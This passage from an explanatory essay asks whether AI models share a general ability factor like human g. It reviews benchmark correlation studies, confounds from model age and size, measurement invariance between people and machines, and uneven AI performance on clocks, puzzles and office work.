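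De la Fuente and colleagues then used the participants' DNA to estimate genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic differences associated with higher scores on one test are also associated with higher scores on another. The genetic correlations averaged 0.53, more than twice the correlation between the scores themselves. In a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.52.

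A genetic general factor accounted for an average of 58.4 percent of the genetic variance in the seven UK Biobank tests. This is a share of the genetic part of the differences between people, not of all the differences. The share was 95 percent for a task in which people alternated between numbers and letters in order, but only 9 percent for reaction time.

These results show that many of the same genes matter for different abilities, but not how. A gene might affect a single general capacity, an element that several tests share, or one ability that then helps others develop. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their findings cannot distinguish between such explanations. They also studied only people of European ancestry living in the UK.

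A person's environment can also link abilities. The economist William Dickens and the political scientist James Flynn proposed that people with higher ability end up in better environments, which raise their ability further. For example, a child who reads well might get into a better school and learn more mathematics there. But a better environment does not raise all abilities equally. Average IQ scores have risen by about one standard deviation per generation, possibly because of better nutrition and education, and the gains have differed across subtests.

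AI systems have no genes, but nearly all large language models have the same basic architecture, the transformer. This is a type of neural network that relates each word in a text to the others. The shared design cannot explain why one model scores higher than another, but it does limit how models differ. Many of their differences, such as size, amount of training text and training method, affect a wide range of abilities. A better training method can improve all of these abilities, much as a gene that affects the whole brain might.

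### Developers who improve everything at once

Scores would also correlate in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each skill separately. Suppose three companies have training budgets of 1, 10 and 100 million dollars, each spends half on mathematics and half on office skills, and training in one doesn't improve the other. The company with the largest budget will have the best model in both subjects and the one with the smallest will have the worst, so the scores will correlate strongly. But if a fourth company spends 100 million dollars on mathematics alone, its model may win an olympiad medal and still be useless for office work.

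Parents and schools also try to develop many abilities at once, but they start with a child who already has most of the basic ones. AI developers have to decide which abilities to work on, and may leave out those that are expensive to train or hard to score.

### Shared equipment and missing faculties

Nearly all people share the common floor because they have much the same parts, including the same brain regions connected in much the same way. People therefore differ mainly in how well these parts work rather than in which ones they have. If one person's nerve cells work slightly better than another's, they probably do so throughout the brain, which would raise many abilities together.

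An AI system may lack a whole faculty. People who do well on a written test about the rules of the road are probably also somewhat better drivers. But a text-only language model could get full marks on the test without being able to drive, while the software in a driverless car may drive well and be unable to take the test. In a group containing both kinds of system, the two scores would correlate negatively. Someone who generalises from people would misjudge either system, because nearly all people have the faculties for both tasks.

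Defenders of a general factor in AI can answer that this comparison mixes very different machines. Forecasters mostly care about large language models, which have very similar architectures, training text and methods. Their progress has come more from larger models and more data, which improved many abilities together, than from adding separate parts for separate tasks. Many can now also interpret images, operate a computer and save notes for later conversations, so they lack fewer faculties than before. Models this similar should have a general factor of their own, and their benchmark scores do correlate strongly.

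This answer is convincing about correlations among language models, but it doesn't show that a model's abilities are at similar levels by human standards. Models that share strengths also share weaknesses, and if they all lack an ability, they all fail the tasks that depend on it, so their scores on those tasks don't vary. A table of correlations between AI models can therefore leave out abilities that every model lacks, just as human test batteries leave out clock-reading.

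| Possible cause of correlation | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Single underlying capacity | Disputed; nobody has identified it | None known; training compute has a similar effect when spread widely |
| Overlapping elements | Very likely | Yes, especially among text tasks |
| Abilities helping one another grow | Likely, with some evidence from children | Possible; depends on transfer during training |
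| Executive bottleneck | Plausible, but evidence is mixed | Possible, with different bottlenecks |
| Shared genetic influences | Yes, to very different degrees across abilities | No genes; better designs and training methods can affect many skills |
| Shared environment | Likely | Yes, through overlapping training text |
| Deliberate improvement of many skills | Partly, through parents and schools | Yes, through developers' choices |
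| Same basic equipment | Yes, in nearly everyone | Largely among language models, but not between them and people |

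## How strongly abilities correlate across AI models

Scores on different benchmarks correlate across language models, consistent with claim (a). The strength of the correlation is less certain because most studies mix old models with new ones and small models with very large ones.

### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic".

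This conflicts with a general factor less than it seems to. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. If every pair had correlated at 0.56, the first principal component would have accounted for (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 = 58 percent of the variance, near the top of the usual range for people. Twenty-nine models are also very few for separating three factors. Ryan Kearns describes the three-factor model's fit as poor in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

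Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranks models that anyone can download. They chose 12 tests to match four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: solving unfamiliar problems, knowledge of particular fields, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. A smaller factor linked specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

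Ilić and Gignac were reluctant to call this factor intelligence. Psychologists distinguish achievement, or what a person has learned, from the ability to work out something new. Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of that ability and suggested the name "artificial general achievement". On this reading, one model outscores another on most tests mainly because it has learned more from its training text. Their abstract does not settle whether the factor reflects achievement or intelligence.

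### Newer and larger comparisons

Epoch AI's median rank correlation of 0.73 came from benchmarks in four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI has also run a principal component analysis, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, a share that is typical in studies of people but lower than most studies of AI models report. One likely reason for the lower share is that the benchmarks were unusually varied. They included exam questions, programming problems, using a desktop computer, answering questions about videos and building a factory in a computer game. The second component, the "Claudiness" pattern, was barely larger than random numbers would produce.

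*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected scores up to May 2026 for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the data with no missing scores, the first component accounted for 78 to 90 percent of the variance, and the first two accounted for more than 90 percent.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether the pattern holds for new models. For each of 27 models, they used five of its scores to predict the others, learning the relations between benchmarks only from data that predated the model's release. The median error was 4.83 points, on benchmarks mostly scored from 0 to 100. This suggests that the relations between benchmarks carry over at least partly to new models.

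Their second factor had coding, long documents and several Claude models at one end, and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Epoch AI's second component also had Claude models at the opposite end from advanced mathematics. Because two analyses with different data and methods found a similar small departure from a single dimension, it is more believable than it would be from Epoch AI's borderline result alone.

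### Old and new models in the same table

The most serious problem with these figures is that newer models are generally better, which can produce a high correlation between abilities even when those abilities are unrelated among models of the same age.

Suppose two generations of models take two tests. The older generation averages 30 on both tests and the newer one averages 70. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and a model's score on one test is unrelated to its score on the other. If the generations have equally many models, the overall average is 50, and the pooled correlation follows in three steps:

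- Each generation's average is 20 points from the overall average, which contributes 20² = 400 to the variance of each test. The spread within generations contributes another 10² = 100, so the total variance is 500.
- The covariance between the tests comes entirely from the gap between the generations. It is 20 × 20 = 400.
- The correlation is 400 / 500 = 0.8.

With five such tests, the first component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84 percent of the variance. Yet knowing that one new model beats another on the first test would not help predict which is better on the second.

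The pooled correlation also changes little when abilities correlate within a generation. If the correlation within each generation were 0.5 instead of 0, the covariance would rise by 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the pooled correlation would rise from 0.8 to 450 / 500 = 0.9. This small rise reflects a change from no relation within generations to a fairly strong one.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. One benchmark it uses, from the evaluation group METR, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. That benchmark has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI says this helps explain why the METR benchmark and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, correlate highly with other benchmarks on which current models differ.

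Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He had scores for 19 models on each of five benchmarks, which cover general exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. These remainders still correlated at 0.71 on average, and their first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance.

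Most of the correlation therefore remained, but subtracting a straight-line trend removes only the effect of steady progress. If scores jumped when a new training method arrived, models from before and after the jump would still differ on every test, which would still inflate the correlation somewhat.

Krakauer's other approach was to analyse models from the same period separately, using four of the five benchmarks:

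| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. Developers used to improve models in the same way, by making them bigger and training them on more text, but then some began to concentrate on reasoning and others on code or tools such as web search.

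That explanation is plausible, but the drop to 64 percent is very weak evidence for it. When only four models take two unrelated tests and scores follow a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so 0.9 is no more surprising than a result near 0. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight models from the second period, about one shuffle in 20 produced a first component of 61 percent or more by chance. With four models, chance would produce one that large more often. The 64 percent figure is therefore compatible both with no correlation and with one as strong as before.

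The earlier decline, from 92 to 80 percent, compares a result from eight models with one from seven. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.96.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models trading some ability at one kind of task for more at another.

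But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one test must therefore have negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders are equally variable across the five tests, the average correlation must be −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. Even after the subtraction, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53, which suggests two loose groups of skills.

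### Small and large models in the same table

Mixing models of different sizes has much the same effect as mixing models from different dates. A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in its network. Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard range from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion, and the large ones tend to be better at most tasks.

Kearns measured how much of the correlation comes from size, using 4,395 of the leaderboard's models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, judging whether an argument is valid and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve looking up items in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle.

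Kearns then fitted a curve to predict each task score from model size, and correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The first component's share of the variance fell from about 62 to 49 percent. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but among models with the same number of parameters, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others.

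Kearns goes further, arguing that the general factor is a stand-in for model size and that modelling it as an ability makes the analysis worse. In an ordinary factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. In a second analysis, Kearns allowed size to influence the factors and rescaled the scores, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. The two largest factors then accounted for 41 and 36 percent.

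Kearns's own results undercut this argument. With the rescaled scores but no information about size, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent, almost the same split. So the rescaling, not the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Two factors can also correlate with each other, so splitting one factor into two does not show that the abilities are separate. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of what size contributes.

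Whether to remove the effect of size depends on which models are being compared. Someone choosing between a small model and a large one should keep it, because the large model is probably better at both tasks. For two leading models of similar size, the lower correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is more relevant.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard answered individual questions. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a strong general factor and a smaller factor for each of the six benchmarks. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but several of the smaller factors did not. The part of instruction-following that was separate from general ability depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training. Some tuning methods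 associated with better instruction-following were also associated with worse reasoning about short stories.

Hardy and colleagues also re-ranked the models by the general factor, after allowing for differences in who submitted them and how they were tuned. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, although about 90 percent stayed in the top tenth. This suggests that benchmarks separate good models from mediocre ones fairly well but are much less reliable for ranking the best ones.

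### Overlapping tests

Two benchmarks can correlate because they test nearly the same thing. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives the example of college chemistry and high-school chemistry. A table of scores on dozens of school and university subjects will have a large first component even if the subjects have little to do with, say, operating a computer.

The apparent number of abilities therefore depends on the choice of tests. The same paper analysed three tables of scores and needed 2, 6 and 8 components to account for 90 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a factor analysis of 156 models in which all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. It describes this partly as a weakness of current testing, because many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

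Hardy and colleagues also found pairs of individual questions whose answers correlated more than any of their six structures could explain, including pairs from different benchmarks. Shared question formats or marking rules could cause this, as could abilities that the benchmark labels don't describe.

### Missing scores

Developers choose which results to publish, and testers concentrate on popular models and benchmarks, so many scores are missing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could fill only 23.3 percent of their table, and Krakauer could fill 42 percent of his. Because principal component analysis needs complete data, researchers have to fill the gaps or discard most of the table.

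Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar known scores would also have similar missing ones, which is close to what the analysis is supposed to test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead looked for blocks of the table with no gaps, but the blocks were small. One had 42 models and only 4 benchmarks, and another had only 6 models and 13 benchmarks. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the largest component must account for at least a fifth of the variance, and by chance it will usually account for far more.

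In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running all the tests themselves. They gave 109,564 questions from 163 tasks to 65 models from 26 organisations. One factor accounted for almost 70 percent of the variance, and up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

This is probably the cleanest of the large data sets, and it shows that missing scores do not cause the general factor. Krumdick and colleagues also used the data to predict a new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks from its answers to just 16 well-chosen questions, with an average error below 7 percentage points.

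The 70 percent figure still includes the effect of model size, since the models ranged from half a billion parameters to the largest commercial systems. The main analysis left out reasoning models because they are expensive to test, although a small trial with one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy. Nearly all the tasks were short and had a definite right answer. Much office work consists of long tasks with several steps, and Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may require abilities their questions barely test.

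### Models that are copies of one another

A correlation across the 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard is less precise than one across 4,000 people, because many of the entries are variants of a few original models. Some variants are fine-tuned, meaning they were trained a little further. Others are compressed copies, or merges that combine the parameters of several models.

Such variants inherit most of their strengths and weaknesses. They give popular families more weight and make the result look more certain than it is, though they do not necessarily raise the correlation. A single correlation of 0.64 would have a margin of error of about ±0.02 if it came from 4,395 independent models. Kearns notes that the leaderboard's entries have only 64 distinct architectures, and if each counted as one independent model, the margin would be about ±0.15. The true margin is probably between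 these, because models with the same architecture can still differ in training.

### Measurements that make the correlation too low

Other errors can make abilities look less correlated than they are. When the leading models all score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, the small differences between their scores are a poor measure of ability. This may be why Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between an older programming benchmark, on which recent models had little room to improve, and a difficult general-knowledge exam.

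Random error also lowers measured correlations more when models' true scores are close together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points when a tester repeats a benchmark, and by more than 5 points when testers use different software. Suppose a group of leading models has true scores with a standard deviation of 5 points on each of two tests, and random error adds a standard deviation of 3. The variance on each test is then 25 + 9 = 34, of which 25 reflects ability. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.7 × 25/34, or about 0.51.

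### The correlation among models of the same date

The useful figure for a forecaster is the correlation among models released at about the same time, but no study has measured it with a large sample of current models. Krakauer's 0.71 after removing the trend comes closest. With 19 models, a single correlation of that size has a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Kearns's 0.48 comes from far more models, but it controls for model size, not release date. Those models are also all from before March 2025, when the leaderboard closed because its benchmarks did not cover the newer reasoning and computer-use skills.

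Together these results suggest a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 between two typical text benchmarks, though 0.3 or 0.9 would not be very surprising. The correlation may be lower among the few leading models, which differ less in size and general quality. Even 0.5 exceeds the correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 among the four human tests in the UK Biobank data, so claim (a) holds for models of the same date as well as for the pooled tables.

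A correlation of this size still leaves many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the model that does better on one test also does better on another is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. At a correlation of 0.8, about the average Krakauer found before removing the trend, the chance is 80 percent. At 0.7 it is 75 percent, and at 0.5 it is 67 percent. So if two companies release models in the same month and one does better at olympiad mathematics, the other will still do better on a typical second benchmark between a quarter and a third of the time.

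## Why correlated scores do not imply a human-like profile

Suppose three successive AI models take a mathematics test and a clock-reading test. On both scales, 0 is the average person and each unit is one standard deviation among people. The scores are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −6 |
| Second | +1 | −4 |
| Third | +4 | −1 |

The correlation between the two tests is 1, the highest possible. Yet every model is five standard deviations worse at reading clocks than at mathematics. Only about one person in 32,000 is better at mathematics than the third model, but about five people in six are better than it at reading clocks.

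Correlation does not reflect this gap because the formula first subtracts each test's average. The averages here are 1.33 and −3.67, and subtracting them turns both columns into −2.33, −0.33 and 2.67. The correlation would still be 1 if the models were five standard deviations better at clocks, or fifty worse. Factor analysis and principal component analysis usually start from correlations, so they do not reflect the gap either. The strong correlations among AI models therefore support claim (a) but leave open claim (b), that a model's levels are roughly even by human standards.

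A forecaster who knew only the third model's mathematics score, and applied the human prediction rule with a correlation of 0.5, would predict a clock score of +2, which is three standard deviations too high. The whole table shows that the clock score is always the mathematics score minus five, so a forecaster who had it would expect the models to reach the human average on clocks when they reach +5 in mathematics. A correlation among models helps with forecasting only once someone has measured the gap between the scores.

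### Why a factor among models is not an IQ

A test has measurement invariance across two populations if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. Two test-takers with the same ability then have the same expected score, whichever population they come from. For a test that depends on one factor, the expected score is:

expected score = intercept + loading × position on the factor

A test's intercept is the expected score of a test-taker at 0 on the factor. To compare the levels of people and machines on the factor, a researcher needs each test to have the same loading and intercept in both populations.

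In the clock example, the mathematics score can represent the factor. Among the AI models, the clock test has a loading of 1 and an intercept of −5. Among people, the intercept is 0 because people of average mathematical skill read clocks about as well as the average person. A clock score of −1 would suggest that a person is somewhat below average in mathematics, but the AI model with that clock score has a mathematics score of +4. Researchers can't determine the intercepts from correlations within each population, so they have to give the same tests to people and AI models.

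Without equal intercepts, a machine's IQ depends mostly on which tests the examiner picks. IQ scales set the human average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. The third model would have an IQ of 160 on mathematics alone and 85 on clocks alone. If the examiner averaged the two tests and they correlate at 0.5 among people, the average would have a standard deviation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so the model's average of 1.5 would convert to an IQ of 126.

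The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a general factor works among humans because their brains are similar to one another, and among language models for the same reason. The two factors correlate only weakly. An AI model's score on an IQ test, or a person's score on an AI benchmark, would still give some information about general ability, but much less. The essay adds that human profiles look smooth partly because test designers avoid questions that depend on specialised knowledge, familiarity with a language or the absence of a disability. It also warns against treating the human profile as naturally even, since a bat could reasonably describe people as having excellent vision and terrible sonar. For an office job, though, the human profile is the relevant standard, because employers designed the job around it.

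### The same test in words and in pictures

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* provides some direct evidence that tests work differently in people and machines. It adapts three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and reports results from ten AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the first, the test-taker identifies the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In the second, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that cannot contain one. The third is a card-sorting game with an unstated rule that changes without warning.

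The box-search score, from 0 to 1, is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of moves without an avoidable mistake. Eleven people averaged 0.90 when they had to remember their own moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so most of their difficulty was remembering. The AI models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the testers added a written description to the picture. People did about equally well with either format.

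A score of 0.6 on this test would therefore suggest poor memory in a person, but in GPT-5 it reflected difficulty using information that was already in the picture, so the test lacks measurement invariance between people and GPT-5.

The pattern puzzles gave a similar result. People solved 81 percent of the picture version but only 43 percent of a multiple-choice version written in symbols. GPT-5 scored 54 percent on the symbol version, and Grok 4 Fast scored 69 percent. This comparison is weaker because the two versions used different puzzles and only nine people took the symbol version.

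The best models matched or beat people on the written versions of all three tests, so most of the gap came from the picture versions. Scores on the picture versions could also vary greatly between attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box search, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs. Newer models may well have overcome these weaknesses, but the results would still show that one test can expose different weaknesses in people and machines.

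### People and AI models on four axes

Item response theory is a family of models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on a shared scale. In the simplest version, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). This chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher.

A single scale of this kind cannot describe people and AI models together. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, and score near chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have done the reverse. The puzzles are therefore easier than the science questions for most people, but have been harder for many AI models.

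In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an analysis with four scales, or axes, instead of one. Its test-takers were AI models and nine tiers of people, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four loadings, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

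Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, g is the score from guessing, and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. On a four-option exam, g is 0.25. A test-taker whose weighted abilities equal the difficulty is halfway up the curve and has an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most clearly on each one. At the end of August 2026, the leading AI models compared with people as follows:

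| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics questions | Above all nine tiers of people |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below the expert tiers |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and remote work projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that many models find easy | Unknown, because no leading model had taken the most typical tests |

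On one set of chemistry questions, the best AI model scored 81 percent and experts in the field scored 43 percent. On a graduate-level science test, skilled generalists scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The lab thinks AI models' large advantage in science reflects how widely they can recall facts across a field more than how well they could do research.

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than a single-axis version did. This is strong evidence against describing people and AI models with one number, but the estimates of each human tier's position are less certain. The lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs found different axes until the lab added two assumptions. One was that higher human tiers, such as experts, are at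 least as good at everything as lower tiers, such as generalists. The other was that a new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the human tiers differently, lower on long agentic tasks and higher on abstract puzzles. In those four runs, the leading AI models were still below the average person at puzzles but close to passing every human tier on agentic tasks. The models therefore look more uneven in these runs than in the other six.

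The analysis also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each benchmark has the same difficulty and loadings for people and AI models. The box-search results suggest that this can be wrong. The analysis also adds up the four abilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, which is doubtful for many jobs. The lab tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation did not converge.

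One of the gaps in the table has since largely closed. The lab expected AI models to reach expert level on the puzzle axis in spring 2027. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in which the test-taker must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to solve it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

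MindStudio, an AI software company, points out that this score relied on an adapter. It also notes that OpenAI's chart compares the score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. That does not change the comparison with people, and abstract puzzles are no longer a good example of something most people can do and AI cannot.

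### Scores on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult's breadth and level of mental skill. The paper scores AI models on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and 100 points would mean AGI.

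| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but the profile did not become more even, as the standard deviation across the ten abilities rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points. GPT-5 reached the maximum in mathematics and in reading and writing, while three abilities did not improve. The true profile was probably more uneven than these scores, because a model gets no extra points for being better than an educated adult.

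The zero for storing long-term memories means the system cannot keep learning from recent experience, such as by remembering a story or a user's corrections after a delay. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights hide how serious such a gap is. A system can add 9 points to its total for speed even if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven profiles by replacing the plain average with a family of averages:

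average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the level of one ability, from 0 to 1, and lower values of p give weak abilities more influence. At p = 1, the formula gives the plain average, which is 57 percent for GPT-5. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49 percent. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the levels together, so GPT-5's zero for memory makes the result zero.

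The best average depends on the purpose. A low value of p is more realistic for a job in which every step needs a different ability, while the plain average is better for tasks that an employer can assign one at a time.

Both models are now old, but no comparable scores for their successors seem to have replaced these. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) still relied on the 2025 results to conclude that the systems fall short of an educated adult. Many newer systems can save notes and look them up later, which at least partly makes up for the memory gap in practice. Reynolds, who describes long inputs and outside retrieval as ways to fake persistence, would not count this. But an employer would mostly care whether the system remembers a client's instructions, however it does so.

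### Current performance on clocks and office work

Reading analogue clocks is easy for people, but until recently AI models did it very badly. ClockBench launched in September 2025 with 180 pictures of analogue clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that five people read 89.1 percent of them correctly, while the best of eleven AI models read 13.3 percent correctly. The typical human error was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour.

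Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that the best model read 50.1 percent of the clocks correctly and that a model had earned a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Max was reading 66.7 percent correctly, compared with 90.7 percent for people. GPT-6 Astra is newer, so the gap may already be smaller.

AI models also remain uneven at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capability. The result comes from one small organisation with its own standard, but it addresses a question close to the one in the olympiad inference.

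The gaps between AI models were also very wide in a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, which required models to handle changing responsibilities and follow company rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. Anyone who treats "AI" as a single thing will therefore be badly wrong about some systems, even if they are right about the leader.

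OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how unevenly the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, perform across its research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October 2026 the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

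This gap is large, but it is not by itself evidence of a profile unlike a human's, because people may also find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code. To test claim (b), OpenAI would need the success rates of human researchers on the same two kinds of task. Still, the average success rate reveals little about how well the agents do a particular job. An employer who knew only that they succeeded about half the time would underestimate them at monitoring and overestimate them at writing serving code.

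Using a computer is another basic office skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Latent Space reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest problems, which almost no one can solve. The two percentages are not on the same scale, but a person who scored that high in mathematics would almost certainly have no trouble filling in online forms and updating customer records.

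### Is the profile evening out?

The weakest abilities have improved quickly. In a year, the gap between people and the best AI model on ClockBench shrank from 76 percentage points to 24. At the same pace, it would close in early 2027. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten human abilities, and GPT-5 on only one. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so part of the rise may not come from better agents.

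These improvements do not necessarily make the profile more even, because the strongest abilities have improved too. In September 2025, when AI models could barely read a clock, their best-known feats in mathematics were olympiad medals. A year later, OpenAI reports, GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. People already score close to the maximum on a clock test, so an AI model can match them but can hardly exceed them by much, whereas mathematics has no such limit. A model can therefore reach the human level on more and more ordinary tasks while the gap between its best and worst abilities grows.

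Whether that distance is growing also depends on the unit. The essay on y-axes shows this with METR's measure of the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 scored 719. This upgrade was a bigger step in minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings.

Measuring an AI model's gap from people in human standard deviations can also mislead. People's scores would hardly differ on an easy clock test, so a model that made only a few mistakes could be many standard deviations below average. The hypothetical gap of five standard deviations might be a serious handicap or a minor nuisance, depending on the test.

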